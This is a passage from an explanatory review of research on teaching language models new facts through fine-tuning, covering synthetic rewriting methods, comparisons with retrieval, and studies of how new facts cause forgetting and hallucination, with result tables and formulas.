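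The thesis also includes a check of 150 sentences from the EntiGraph text. About half were interpretations rather than facts, and the source supported 94.4% of the rest. Yang expects more invented claims with harder material, such as research papers. On a smaller collection of 15 technical lectures, EntiGraph raised exam accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9%, a much smaller gain than on the stories.

Lin and colleagues used questions without answer options. The 3,449 questions in SimpleWikiQA are about obscure facts in Wikipedia, and those in FinanceBench are about companies' financial filings. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method, mixed with 10% general pretraining text.

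| Training or prompt | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Rephrasing | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, test not described | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| Right document in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 65.9% | 44.4% |

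On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did as well without a document as the original model did when given the right one. The financial questions often require calculation or reasoning, and on those, providing the document still helped far more than training.

Wikipedia was part of Llama's pretraining data, so some of the SimpleWikiQA gain may come from knowledge the model already had and fine-tuning made easier to recall. The comparison between methods is more informative, because every method used the same documents. Models trained on repeated copies of the documents answered 16% of the questions correctly, compared with about two thirds for Active Reading.

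Lin and colleagues also checked whether Active Reading worked better because its texts contained more of the answers. For a sample of 100 questions, the synthetic question-answer pairs covered slightly more of the answers than the Active Reading texts did. But the Active Reading texts for a given document had fewer phrases in common with one another, and Lin and colleagues think this variety explains the better results.

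Active Reading worked less well as the number of documents grew. The SimpleWikiQA documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Adding 4 or 16 times as many other articles substantially lowered accuracy on the original questions. Lin and colleagues overcame this by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and adding much more general pretraining text. They then trained a model called WikiExpert on 1 trillion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia and 1 trillion tokens of general text, going through both four times.

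WikiExpert has 8 billion parameters and scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the wider set from which SimpleWikiQA comes. The original model scored 7.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times as large, scored 17.1%. This shows that restating can add facts from a whole encyclopedia, but at a scale closer to pretraining than to most fine-tuning. The training used 8 trillion tokens, more than half of what leading open models used for pretraining in 2024. WikiExpert's score is also far below the 66% on SimpleWikiQA, although the two sets of questions differ.

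### Why rewriting can help without adding information

At best, EntiGraph's output contains only what the source states or implies. Yang, Band and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why training on it still helps. Suppose a document has $V$ entities and directly states a link from one to another with probability $p = \lambda/V$, so that each entity has about $\lambda$ stated links. They assume that training teaches the language model every link stated in its training text and none that it would have to infer. Each synthetic text starts from a random pair of entities. If a chain of stated links leads from the first entity to the second, the text states a link from the first entity to every other entity in the chain.

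After $t$ texts, the model knows roughly this share of all possible links:

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

$C$ is the share of pairs that a chain connects. The formula groups these pairs by how easily a random text covers them. $\mu(k)$ is the share of pairs in group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one new text covers a given pair in that group. As the amount of text grows, accuracy first rises steadily, then gains about the same amount with each doubling, and finally levels off because the generator cannot deduce links that the source does not imply.

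For a large document, the share of possible links between entities that the model could eventually learn is $C = (1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the smallest solution of $\rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$ and $\lambda$ is the average number of stated links per entity. A document with 1,000 entities and an average of two stated links each contains only 0.2% of the possible links. In that case $\rho \approx 0.20$, so the model could eventually learn about 64% of them.

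The formula closely fits the measured scores up to 455 million tokens, though a curve with this many adjustable parameters could fit many smooth trends. Allen-Zhu and Li's results also show that rewording and reordering alone can make a stored fact much easier to extract. The formula doesn't account for this, because it implies that a paraphrase, which repeats links the source already states, adds nothing. EntiGraph probably benefits both from stating links that the source leaves unstated and from rewording those it already contains.

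### Mixing questions with documents

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for the view in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They first compared four existing methods under the same conditions: rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading, and synthetic questions with answers and short explanations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million synthetic tokens generated from the 265 QuALITY stories, which total about 1.6 million tokens by the paper's count.

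All four methods brought diminishing gains as the amount of text grew, and none matched retrieval. Retrieval gave the model, without this additional training, the eight best passages for each question and scored 65.3%. Even with a 70-billion-parameter generator, the older methods scored at least 4.6% lower in relative terms, or about three percentage points.

The larger generator improved synthetic documents but made almost no difference to synthetic questions. Han and colleagues took this as a sign that the two teach different things, and suggested that questions mainly teach a model how to recall and use facts, while documents mainly supply the facts. They therefore mixed synthetic questions and Active Reading documents in equal amounts. Accuracy kept rising with each doubling of the text and reached 67.0% at 700 million tokens, which was 1.7 percentage points (2.6% in relative terms) above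 retrieval.

To test their explanation, they combined documents about the stories with questions about medical records. This worked better than the story documents alone, although the medical questions contain no facts about the stories. Part of the gain from synthetic questions therefore comes from practice in answering. Questions about the stories worked better still, so they probably also help the model learn the facts.

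In a further change, called Focal Rewriting, the generator is given a question along with the document and prompted to focus on that question. Han and colleagues introduced it because Active Reading and rephrasing vary the style of a text but tend to return to the same topics. EntiGraph, by contrast, covers many topics in much the same style. With Focal Rewriting, accuracy on the stories rose to 68.2%, which is 4.4% higher than retrieval in relative terms.

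They then tried the full method on two models of about 8 billion parameters and two more document collections. LongHealth has 400 medical documents, and FinanceBench, as used here, has 1,367 financial ones.

| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
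| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six settings, with an average relative gain of 2.6%. Some of these wins are too small to be certain. Sampling error alone could shift a single score by about two points on LongHealth, which has 400 questions, and by about four on this version of FinanceBench, which has only 150. Training's 2.9-point lead with Llama on QuALITY is much more secure because that benchmark has 4,609 questions.

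Combining training with retrieval did best in all six settings, beating retrieval alone by an average of 5.9 percentage points, or 9.1% in relative terms. An organisation with a working retrieval system might therefore gain more from adding this kind of training than from replacing retrieval with it.

### How much text it takes

Han and colleagues estimated how much synthetic text different sizes of Qwen3 model would need to match retrieval on QuALITY. They trained each model on up to 88 million tokens, about 55 times the length of the stories, and fitted a curve in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each doubling:

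$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 D$$

Here $D$ is the number of synthetic tokens, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each model.

| Model size | Synthetic text needed, as a multiple of the source | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 102 | 163 million |
| 8 billion | 142 | 227 million |
| 4 billion | 177 | 283 million |
| 1.7 billion | 813 | 1.3 billion |

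All four multiples are extrapolations, because the researchers tested only up to 55 in these runs. The figure for the 14B model depends on the trend continuing for just under one more doubling, which seems reasonable. The figure of 813 for the 1.7B model depends on almost four more. A small model could run out of capacity before then, and the older methods had already shown that gains can flatten as the text grows. The difference between large and small models is probably real, but 813 is a rough guess.

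The computing cost is modest for a collection of this size. Han and colleagues estimate it as

$$\text{operations} \approx 2MD + 6ND$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters in the generator and $N$ is the number in the model being trained. With a 70B generator, an 8B model and 700 million tokens, writing the text takes $9.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations and training takes $3.4 \times 10^{19}$. The total would occupy one Nvidia H100 chip for 18.5 hours if the chip always ran at its peak speed, which it would not do in practice.

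Larger collections take longer. At the 8B model's ratio of 142 synthetic tokens per source token, a company with 20 million tokens of documents would need about 2.8 billion synthetic tokens, which would take about 75 hours on the same optimistic assumption. The true figure could be higher, since Lin and colleagues found that facts became harder to learn as they added documents. The company would also have to generate text and train again whenever important documents changed. With retrieval, it could just replace the documents.

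### Where the evidence is thin

Most of the comparisons with retrieval use multiple-choice questions about long texts. A model can answer some of these from a general grasp of the story, and Llama 3 8B scored well above chance on QuALITY before it was trained on the stories. Lin and colleagues' open questions test recall more strictly, and on FinanceBench their method scored well below a prompt containing the right document. Neither kind of test shows that a model can use a new fact in several steps of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found this difficult even for models that could state the fact directly.

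The models were also small by current standards, mostly around 8 billion parameters. Larger models needed less synthetic text in Han and colleagues' experiments, so the method might work better for them, but they also make better use of retrieved passages. In Yang, Band and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 scored 86.1% on QuALITY with the relevant article in its prompt, far above any of the fine-tuned models. Where fine-tuning beat retrieval, it beat the same small model reading a few passages, and an organisation may be able to give those passages to a stronger model.

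These researchers paid less attention to what the models lost. Han and colleagues mixed in 10% general web text to limit forgetting, a method called replay, but did not measure whether it worked. Yang, Band and colleagues also used replay, and showed that their model could still learn to follow instructions and summarise the stories from memory. That check is useful, but they did not compare the model's other abilities before and after training.

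When Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate to fit in more documents, accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Adding more general text restored that accuracy. It also restored accuracy on the new facts, even though the number of training steps on those facts stayed the same. The finished WikiExpert model improved slightly on Natural Questions, from 29.0% to 31.2%, and on TriviaQA, from 64.3% to 68.5%. Both tests cover the kind of fact that Wikipedia contains, so they don't measure whether the model became worse at mathematics or programming.

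## The view that learning new facts damages old ones

A language model stores all its facts in the same weights, so training that adds a new fact also changes weights that hold old ones. Supporters of this view think these changes cause most of the factual errors that appear after fine-tuning. If they are right, a model trained only on facts it already stores should keep its other knowledge, and the losses should begin when it learns something new. The losses should also be worst for old facts that resemble the new ones.

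The regression that Gekhman and colleagues fitted supports this view, since accuracy on old facts dropped as their model learned Unknown ones. But a regression can't show how the damage happens or whether developers could prevent it.

### Training with and without unknown facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for the view in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They sorted facts with the SliCK method and kept only those that a model always or never got right. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. To measure forgetting, they held out other known facts of the same kinds from the training data and tested the model on them.

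In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers removed the unknown facts from the training data, test accuracy held steady and finished at about 96%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained only on known facts.

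In further runs, the researchers trained only the model's attention layers or only its feed-forward layers, which store much of its factual knowledge.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Known test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

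When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot almost nothing. Training just one part of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. With one part, the model learned 24% of the unknown facts and test accuracy was 88%. With another, it learned 9% and accuracy was 92%. The damage therefore depended on how many new facts the model learned. In the two larger models, however, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and only training a single type of attention matrix avoided it.

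Freezing suits developers who only want to change the format or tone of a model's output, but it is no use to an organisation that wants the model to learn facts, such as those in its product catalogue.

One result from Kaplan and colleagues goes against this view. They also tested WeaklyKnown facts, which the model had stated only occasionally and never as its most probable answer. Accuracy on these started at 15% to 17%. It fell to 4% or 5% after fine-tuning only on well-known facts, but stayed near 14% when the training data included unknown ones. The researchers suggest that training only on well-known facts reinforces a way of recalling facts that works only for those the model has stored firmly.

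### Three explanations and a million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues consider three reasons why learning new facts might harm old ones:

- *Answering habit.* The model learns to guess, as Schulman and others conjectured. New facts should then do similar harm whatever they are about.
- *Limited capacity.* The weights can hold only so much, and new facts push out old ones. The harm should grow with the number of facts and affect all kinds of old knowledge.
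- *Interference.* The model represents similar things in similar ways, so learning about one changes its answers about others. The harm should fall mostly on old facts about things that resemble the new ones.

To separate these explanations, they taught the model made-up answers to one question, "Which country is X located in?" In one version, they made the place names by combining pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question and the countries stayed the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both versions.

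With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered the score on known facts by 39 points. The identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. Changing the answers from real countries to invented names or random labels made little difference. A million city-like names then lowered the score by 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers lowered it by 4.

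They then made two intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with random characters. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each type of name and its vectors for real cities. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts after 10,000 new ones |
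|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss of old knowledge grew with its similarity to the new facts, as interference predicts. A simple capacity limit can't explain why a million identifiers did less harm than 10,000 city-like names, although a model might still run out of capacity if it learned more facts than these.

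The evidence against an answering habit is a little weaker. The model also had to answer questions about identifiers, so a general habit of guessing should have done the same damage in both versions. But a model can easily distinguish an identifier from a city, so it might learn to guess specifically about unfamiliar city names. That habit could spread to real cities even if the facts the model had stored about Milan were unchanged.

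By this account, the risk depends partly on the names in an organisation's data. Fine-tuning on a catalogue of drugs with names like zelmarin would be more likely to damage a model's knowledge of real drugs than fine-tuning on a list of random part numbers.

### How learning about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up one product for each stored fact, where $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$:

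$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top \qquad\qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The score $s_y(x)$ measures how strongly the memory supports answer $y$ for subject $x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Keys for similar subjects point in similar directions, so their facts affect one another. If all the keys were at right angles, the facts would not affect one another.

A training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds

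$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model now gives them. The step strengthens the right answer and weakens the answers the model currently favours. For an old subject $x_h$, it changes the score of answer $y$ by

$$\Delta s_y(x_h) = \left(k_{x_h}\cdot k_{x_j}\right)\times \eta\, u_y\cdot\left(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\right)$$

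The first bracket is the overlap between the keys of the old and new subjects. The rest of the formula depends only on the answers and the learning rate.

Suppose that for Milan, Italy scores 6 and Greece scores 4. The model now learns that Bergadena is in Greece. If this second part is 0.01 for Greece and the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, one training step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.007. After 300 such steps on city-like places in Greece, the score has risen by 2.1, and the model says that Milan is in Greece. With identifiers whose keys overlap Milan's by only 0.05, the same 300 steps add 0.15 and the answer stays Italy. (These numbers are invented, and in practice the steps shrink as the model learns each fact.)

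In the experiment, the new places were spread evenly over many countries, so much of the pressure on Milan cancelled out. What remained was partly random, and its typical size grew with the square root of the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance that the model forgets a fact as

$$P_{\text{forget}} \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{r_h}\right), \qquad r_h = \eta\sqrt{\frac{S_h}{d}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_j \left(k_{x_h}\cdot k_{x_j}\right)^2$$

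Here $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival (2 in the example), $r_h$ measures the strength of the random pressure, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and $g$ is a decreasing function. With a hundred times as many new facts, the random pressure is ten times as strong, and halving every overlap halves the pressure. The formula also suggests that facts with a small lead are easier to lose. This matches the results for half-known facts, on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

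The formula ranks the four types of name correctly, but it gives the wrong result when the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers then give an $S_h$ of at least $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2$, or about 200,000, while ten thousand city-like names can't give more than 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage than the city-like names, but they did less. Similarity between whole internal vectors probably overstates the overlap that matters for recall. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

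### Other ways in which new facts could interfere

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace the errors to attention. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen 2.5 1.5B about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as a person's university. In some runs, every training question about one attribute concerned people absent from the pretraining data. Accuracy on that attribute then fell by more than half for people who were in the data. The model also paid less attention to the name in the question, much as Ghosal and colleagues' theory predicts. The damage was much milder when some of the questions about that attribute concerned people in the pretraining data, unless most concerned people absent from it.

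The errors spread mainly to other tasks with similar wording. Dang and colleagues varied the wording of their reasoning tasks, the meaning, or both. Accuracy dropped by 17% to 19% on variants with similar wording and by 6% to 7% on variants with different wording, while changing the meaning made little difference. Shared wording can't explain Kaplan and colleagues' main result, because the city-like names and the identifiers appeared in the same question. But the two mechanisms could occur together, since a model could confuse similar names and also attend less to names in general.

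Dang and colleagues' remedy is to put known facts at the end of training. When these made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known facts among the unknown ones helped less.

Some of the damage may also be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents that randomly paired invented people with real companies, cities, countries and languages. The model's recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones. Recall of the old facts then partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, although the training data contained no old facts, and later slowly declined again.

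They explain this with a memory model similar to Kaplan and colleagues'. Early in training, the quickest way to lower the loss is to make all the new answers more likely. This moves the model's internal vectors for all subjects in the same direction, so the model favours the new answers even for old facts that have different ones, although the differences between those old facts survive. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes, and training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the slow decline.

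When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts never recovered. The type of product gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift remained useful. Palit and colleagues then removed the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts after either kind of training. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Much of what the model seemed to have lost was therefore still in its weights. This result comes from one fairly small model, and the edit also lowered recall of the new facts.

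### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Kaplan and colleagues don't think that forgetting is the price of learning. If new facts do harm by shifting the model's answers about similar things, training can penalise those shifts directly. The method they use is a form of self-distillation, in which a model trains partly towards the outputs of an earlier copy of itself:

1. They fine-tune the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format.
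2. They freeze a copy, called the teacher.
3. They continue training the model on known and unknown facts together, with an added penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities.

At each token, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's and is zero when they are the same. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 and the temperature $\tau$ was 0.5. This temperature concentrates both sets of probabilities more on the most likely tokens.

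With the penalty, accuracy on the known test facts finished about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points for ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, against 94.6% without the penalty. Copying the teacher before any fine-tuning slowed the learning of new facts and gave the worst test accuracy, probably because that teacher had not yet learned the question format.

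Methods that limit changes to the weights rather than to the outputs did less well. LoRA, the best of the four tested, left test accuracy at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation and 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty on the size of weight changes applies equally to all weight changes, including those that affect no similar old fact. The output penalty still worked when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but it had no effect when it covered 76 random tokens.

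This test favoured the method, because half the training data consisted of facts the researchers had already confirmed the model knew. They therefore tried the method on 15,000 unsorted examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They checked recall with 229 questions about facts the model knew well, and had a second model compare the first model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers.

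| Model | Recall of known facts | Answers preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Kaplan and colleagues report that recall fell by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning, measured from the highest recall any run reached. Measured from the model before fine-tuning, it fell by 2.6 points, or about six questions. Differences this small could be chance. The methods rank in the same order as in the main experiment, but ordinary instruction data seems to do much less harm than thousands of unknown facts.

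### Errors far from the updated fact

The facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments were separate from one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied connected facts in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and other things, and checked the facts against Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they mention the same thing, so "Paris is the capital of France" is linked to every other fact about Paris or France.

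For each update, they replaced a true answer with a false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They used LoRA to train four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on 150 questions about the false fact. They mixed in 500 unrelated questions meant to protect other knowledge. Then they counted how many questions the model now got wrong among those it had answered correctly before, about facts one to five links away from the changed one.

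Errors appeared at every distance. In one experiment with Qwen3.5 9B, 94% of the facts one link away and 75% of those five links away became wrong. The rates varied widely between models and experiments. Across about 139,000 pooled comparisons, 52% of the facts became wrong for the same Qwen model and 21% for Gemma 4 31B.

Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts in the graph point to its answer, as happens when the answer is "United States". All four models were more likely to start getting popular facts wrong than rare ones. This is surprising, since models usually know popular facts best. One possible reason is that a model can get "United States" right by guessing a common answer, and such a guess may be easier to disrupt than a firmly stored fact.

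Zhang and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that changing a popular fact spreads more errors than changing a rare one. They describe the pattern as noisy in three of the models. In the experiment that tested remedies on Qwen3.5 9B, changing rare facts did more damage, making 85% of the tested facts wrong on average, compared with 81% for popular ones.

Their remedy, PopAnchor, penalises the model for changing its original probabilities, as self-distillation does, but applies the penalty to a separate set of questions about popular facts. On Qwen3.5 9B, 100 such questions cut the average error rate from 80% to 68%, compared with 75% for random questions and 72% for questions about rare facts. The remedy worked better on one set of public test questions, where the rate fell from 90% to 41%. Popular facts gave the best result in each of these comparisons, but the model still lost a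 large share of what it had known.

### Adding a fact and contradicting one

Zhang and colleagues' results seem at first to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' account. The correlation between how alike two names were and whether the second fact became wrong was only 0.05. The second fact became wrong in 64% of pairs with almost identical names, compared with about 35% of pairs with dissimilar names, but almost identical names made up less than 1% of the pairs.

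However, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity in spelling, while Kaplan and colleagues measured similarity between the model's internal vectors. The names Milan and Athens share few letters, but a model may represent them similarly because both are large European cities. Internal similarity, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, could therefore have a strong effect even if spelling has a weak one.

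It matters more whether training adds new facts or contradicts ones the model has already learned. Kaplan and colleagues did the first, and Zhang and colleagues did the second. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared the two directly in older and smaller models. They taught GPT-2 small 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones, after which it still recalled about 93% of the first set. They then trained it to contradict the 1,000 newer facts, which badly damaged its recall of the original 2,000, even though the contradictions were unrelated to them. Even 10 to 100 contradictions reduced accuracy on the original facts to below 60%.

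GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, showed the same tendency. In full fine-tuning, contradictory facts took about twice as many passes to learn, so longer training could explain some of the damage. But the damage also appeared with LoRA, when the researchers used the same settings for both kinds of fact. So replacing an outdated fact may be riskier than adding a fact about a new product, though nobody has repeated this comparison on the large models that Zhang and colleagues used.

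It is also doubtful that the errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiments spread along the links of the graph. If they had, the error rate should have dropped sharply with distance, but it fell only from 80% at two links to 75% at five. For the tests on public questions, the researchers chose facts that shared no people, places or things with the 100 updates, and about 90% of Qwen3.5 9B's answers still became wrong. General damage to the model would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues prepared 50 unrelated questions to rule this out, but they report no scores for them, and 50 questions could detect only a fairly large decline.

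The finding about popularity also needs more tests. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 codes for biology terms that a model knew before fine-tuning. The model was 90% less likely to lose codes that were in the training data than codes that were not, but a code's popularity did not predict whether the model would lose it. With only 43 codes, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also added no false facts, so popularity may matter only when training contradicts what a model knows.

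### Damage from ten facts

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, looked for damage beyond the kinds of fact they taught. They used LoRA with a rank of 1, the smallest possible, to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know. It learned at least 98% of them in every case. After training, they tested it on the MMLU exam and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common false beliefs. They also took 2,732 facts that the model had always got right before training and counted how many it always got wrong afterwards.

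| Unknown facts in training | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Well-known facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 38.2% | – |
| 1 | 68.2% | 35.9% | 5 |
| 10 | 61.5% | 30.5% | 409 |
| 50 | 66.0% | 30.6% | 392 |
| 100 | 66.3% | 30.4% | 314 |
| 500 | 64.9% | 29.0% | not given |
| 3,000 | 57.9% | 29.4% | not given |

Training on the largest set of facts lowered the MMLU score the most, as the view predicts. Restating facts helps a model learn them, but it lowered the score further, to 44.1% with ten paraphrases of each of the 3,000 facts. Adding one known fact for each unknown one raised the MMLU score to 62.3%, but the TruthfulQA score dropped to 25.7%.

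Fine-tuning also changed how readily the model answered. Beforehand, it declined to answer 15% of the researchers' 21,036 questions, usually because it could not find or verify the information. Training on a single fact cut this to under 4%, and training on ten ended refusals. Some of the facts the model appeared to gain were ones it had previously declined to state. This looks like the answering habit that Kaplan and colleagues rejected as the main cause of forgetting in their own experiments. They tested only facts that their model had answered correctly beforehand, so a change in its willingness to answer would hardly have shown up.

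Some models also began to overuse a few answers. After training on ten facts, the model gave about half as many different answers as before. It answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times in roughly 210,000 answers. Overused answers like this accounted for 29% of the well-known facts that the model lost.

Interference between similar facts can't easily explain why ten facts did more harm than a hundred. The ten facts fitted into a single batch, so the model trained on the same small set at every step, at 20 times the learning rate Kaplan and colleagues used. At least some of the damage probably came from the training method rather than the number of facts.

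## The view that most forgetting comes from training choices

Developers usually choose fine-tuning settings by trying several and keeping the one that scores best on the new task. According to this view, this causes most of the severe forgetting that researchers report. The settings that add the last point or two on the new task can badly damage other abilities, and a developer who tests only the new task won't notice. Gentler settings would keep nearly all of the gain with very little forgetting.

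Papers still often report large losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. In one case, training raised the share of correct maths answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. Supporters of the view would want to know whether other training settings could have produced the same gain in maths without that loss.

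### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the most direct case for this view in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on three tasks: multiple-choice chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool for a request, and questions from the American bar exam. They also tested nine abilities the model already had: coding, mathematics, following instructions, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, avoiding common false beliefs, resisting attempts to bypass its safety training, and refusing harmful requests.

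For each task they tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. They ranked the results by

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is the change in average accuracy on the old abilities, which is negative when the model forgets. A setting that gains 30 points and loses 5 scores 25, and beats one that gains 32 and loses 10.

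Their clearest example comes from rerunning an earlier tool-use experiment. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than with the setting a developer would normally have picked, but it kept 9.27 points more of its old abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is about one correct answer.

The full search gave a more mixed picture:

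| Task | Settings chosen for | Gain on the new task | Loss of old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | New task only | 36.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Chemistry | Gain and retention | 34.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Tool use | Either | 28.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Bar exam | Either | 23.3 points | 9.9 points |

Chemistry fits the view well. On tool use, the best setting for the new task also had the best combined score, so choosing the setting by its new-task score, as is usual, did no harm. The bar exam is an exception, because no setting kept most of the gain with only a small loss elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the best gain fell from 23.3 points to 7.3.

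Testing nine abilities at 21 settings takes a lot of computation, but three of the tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) were enough to pick the same settings as the full set on all three tasks. The researchers found no warning sign of forgetting in the training run itself. The distance the weights moved and the loss on the new task looked much the same whether or not the model forgot badly, so developers have to test old abilities directly.

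### Learning rates in medicine and online shopping

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that the learning rate matters a great deal. One of their datasets, MedCalc, has about 10,000 training examples in which the model must calculate a value, such as a stroke risk score, from a patient's notes. The other, ESCI, has 49,000 pairs of a shopping search and a product, and the model must label each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant to the search.

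The table gives results for MedCalc at learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The general score is an average over instruction following, school mathematics and coding.

| Model | MedCalc, lower rate | MedCalc, higher rate | General, lower rate | General, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |
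| Average | 53.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 38.1% |

On average, the higher learning rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points and lowered scores on the general tests by 31 points. The pattern was similar for the shopping data, except when the training answers contained only a label and no reasoning. In that case, the higher rate did about as well as the lower one.

Lin, Wang and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the damage. If training must improve the loss on the new data by $\Delta$, the loss on old data rises by at most

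$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

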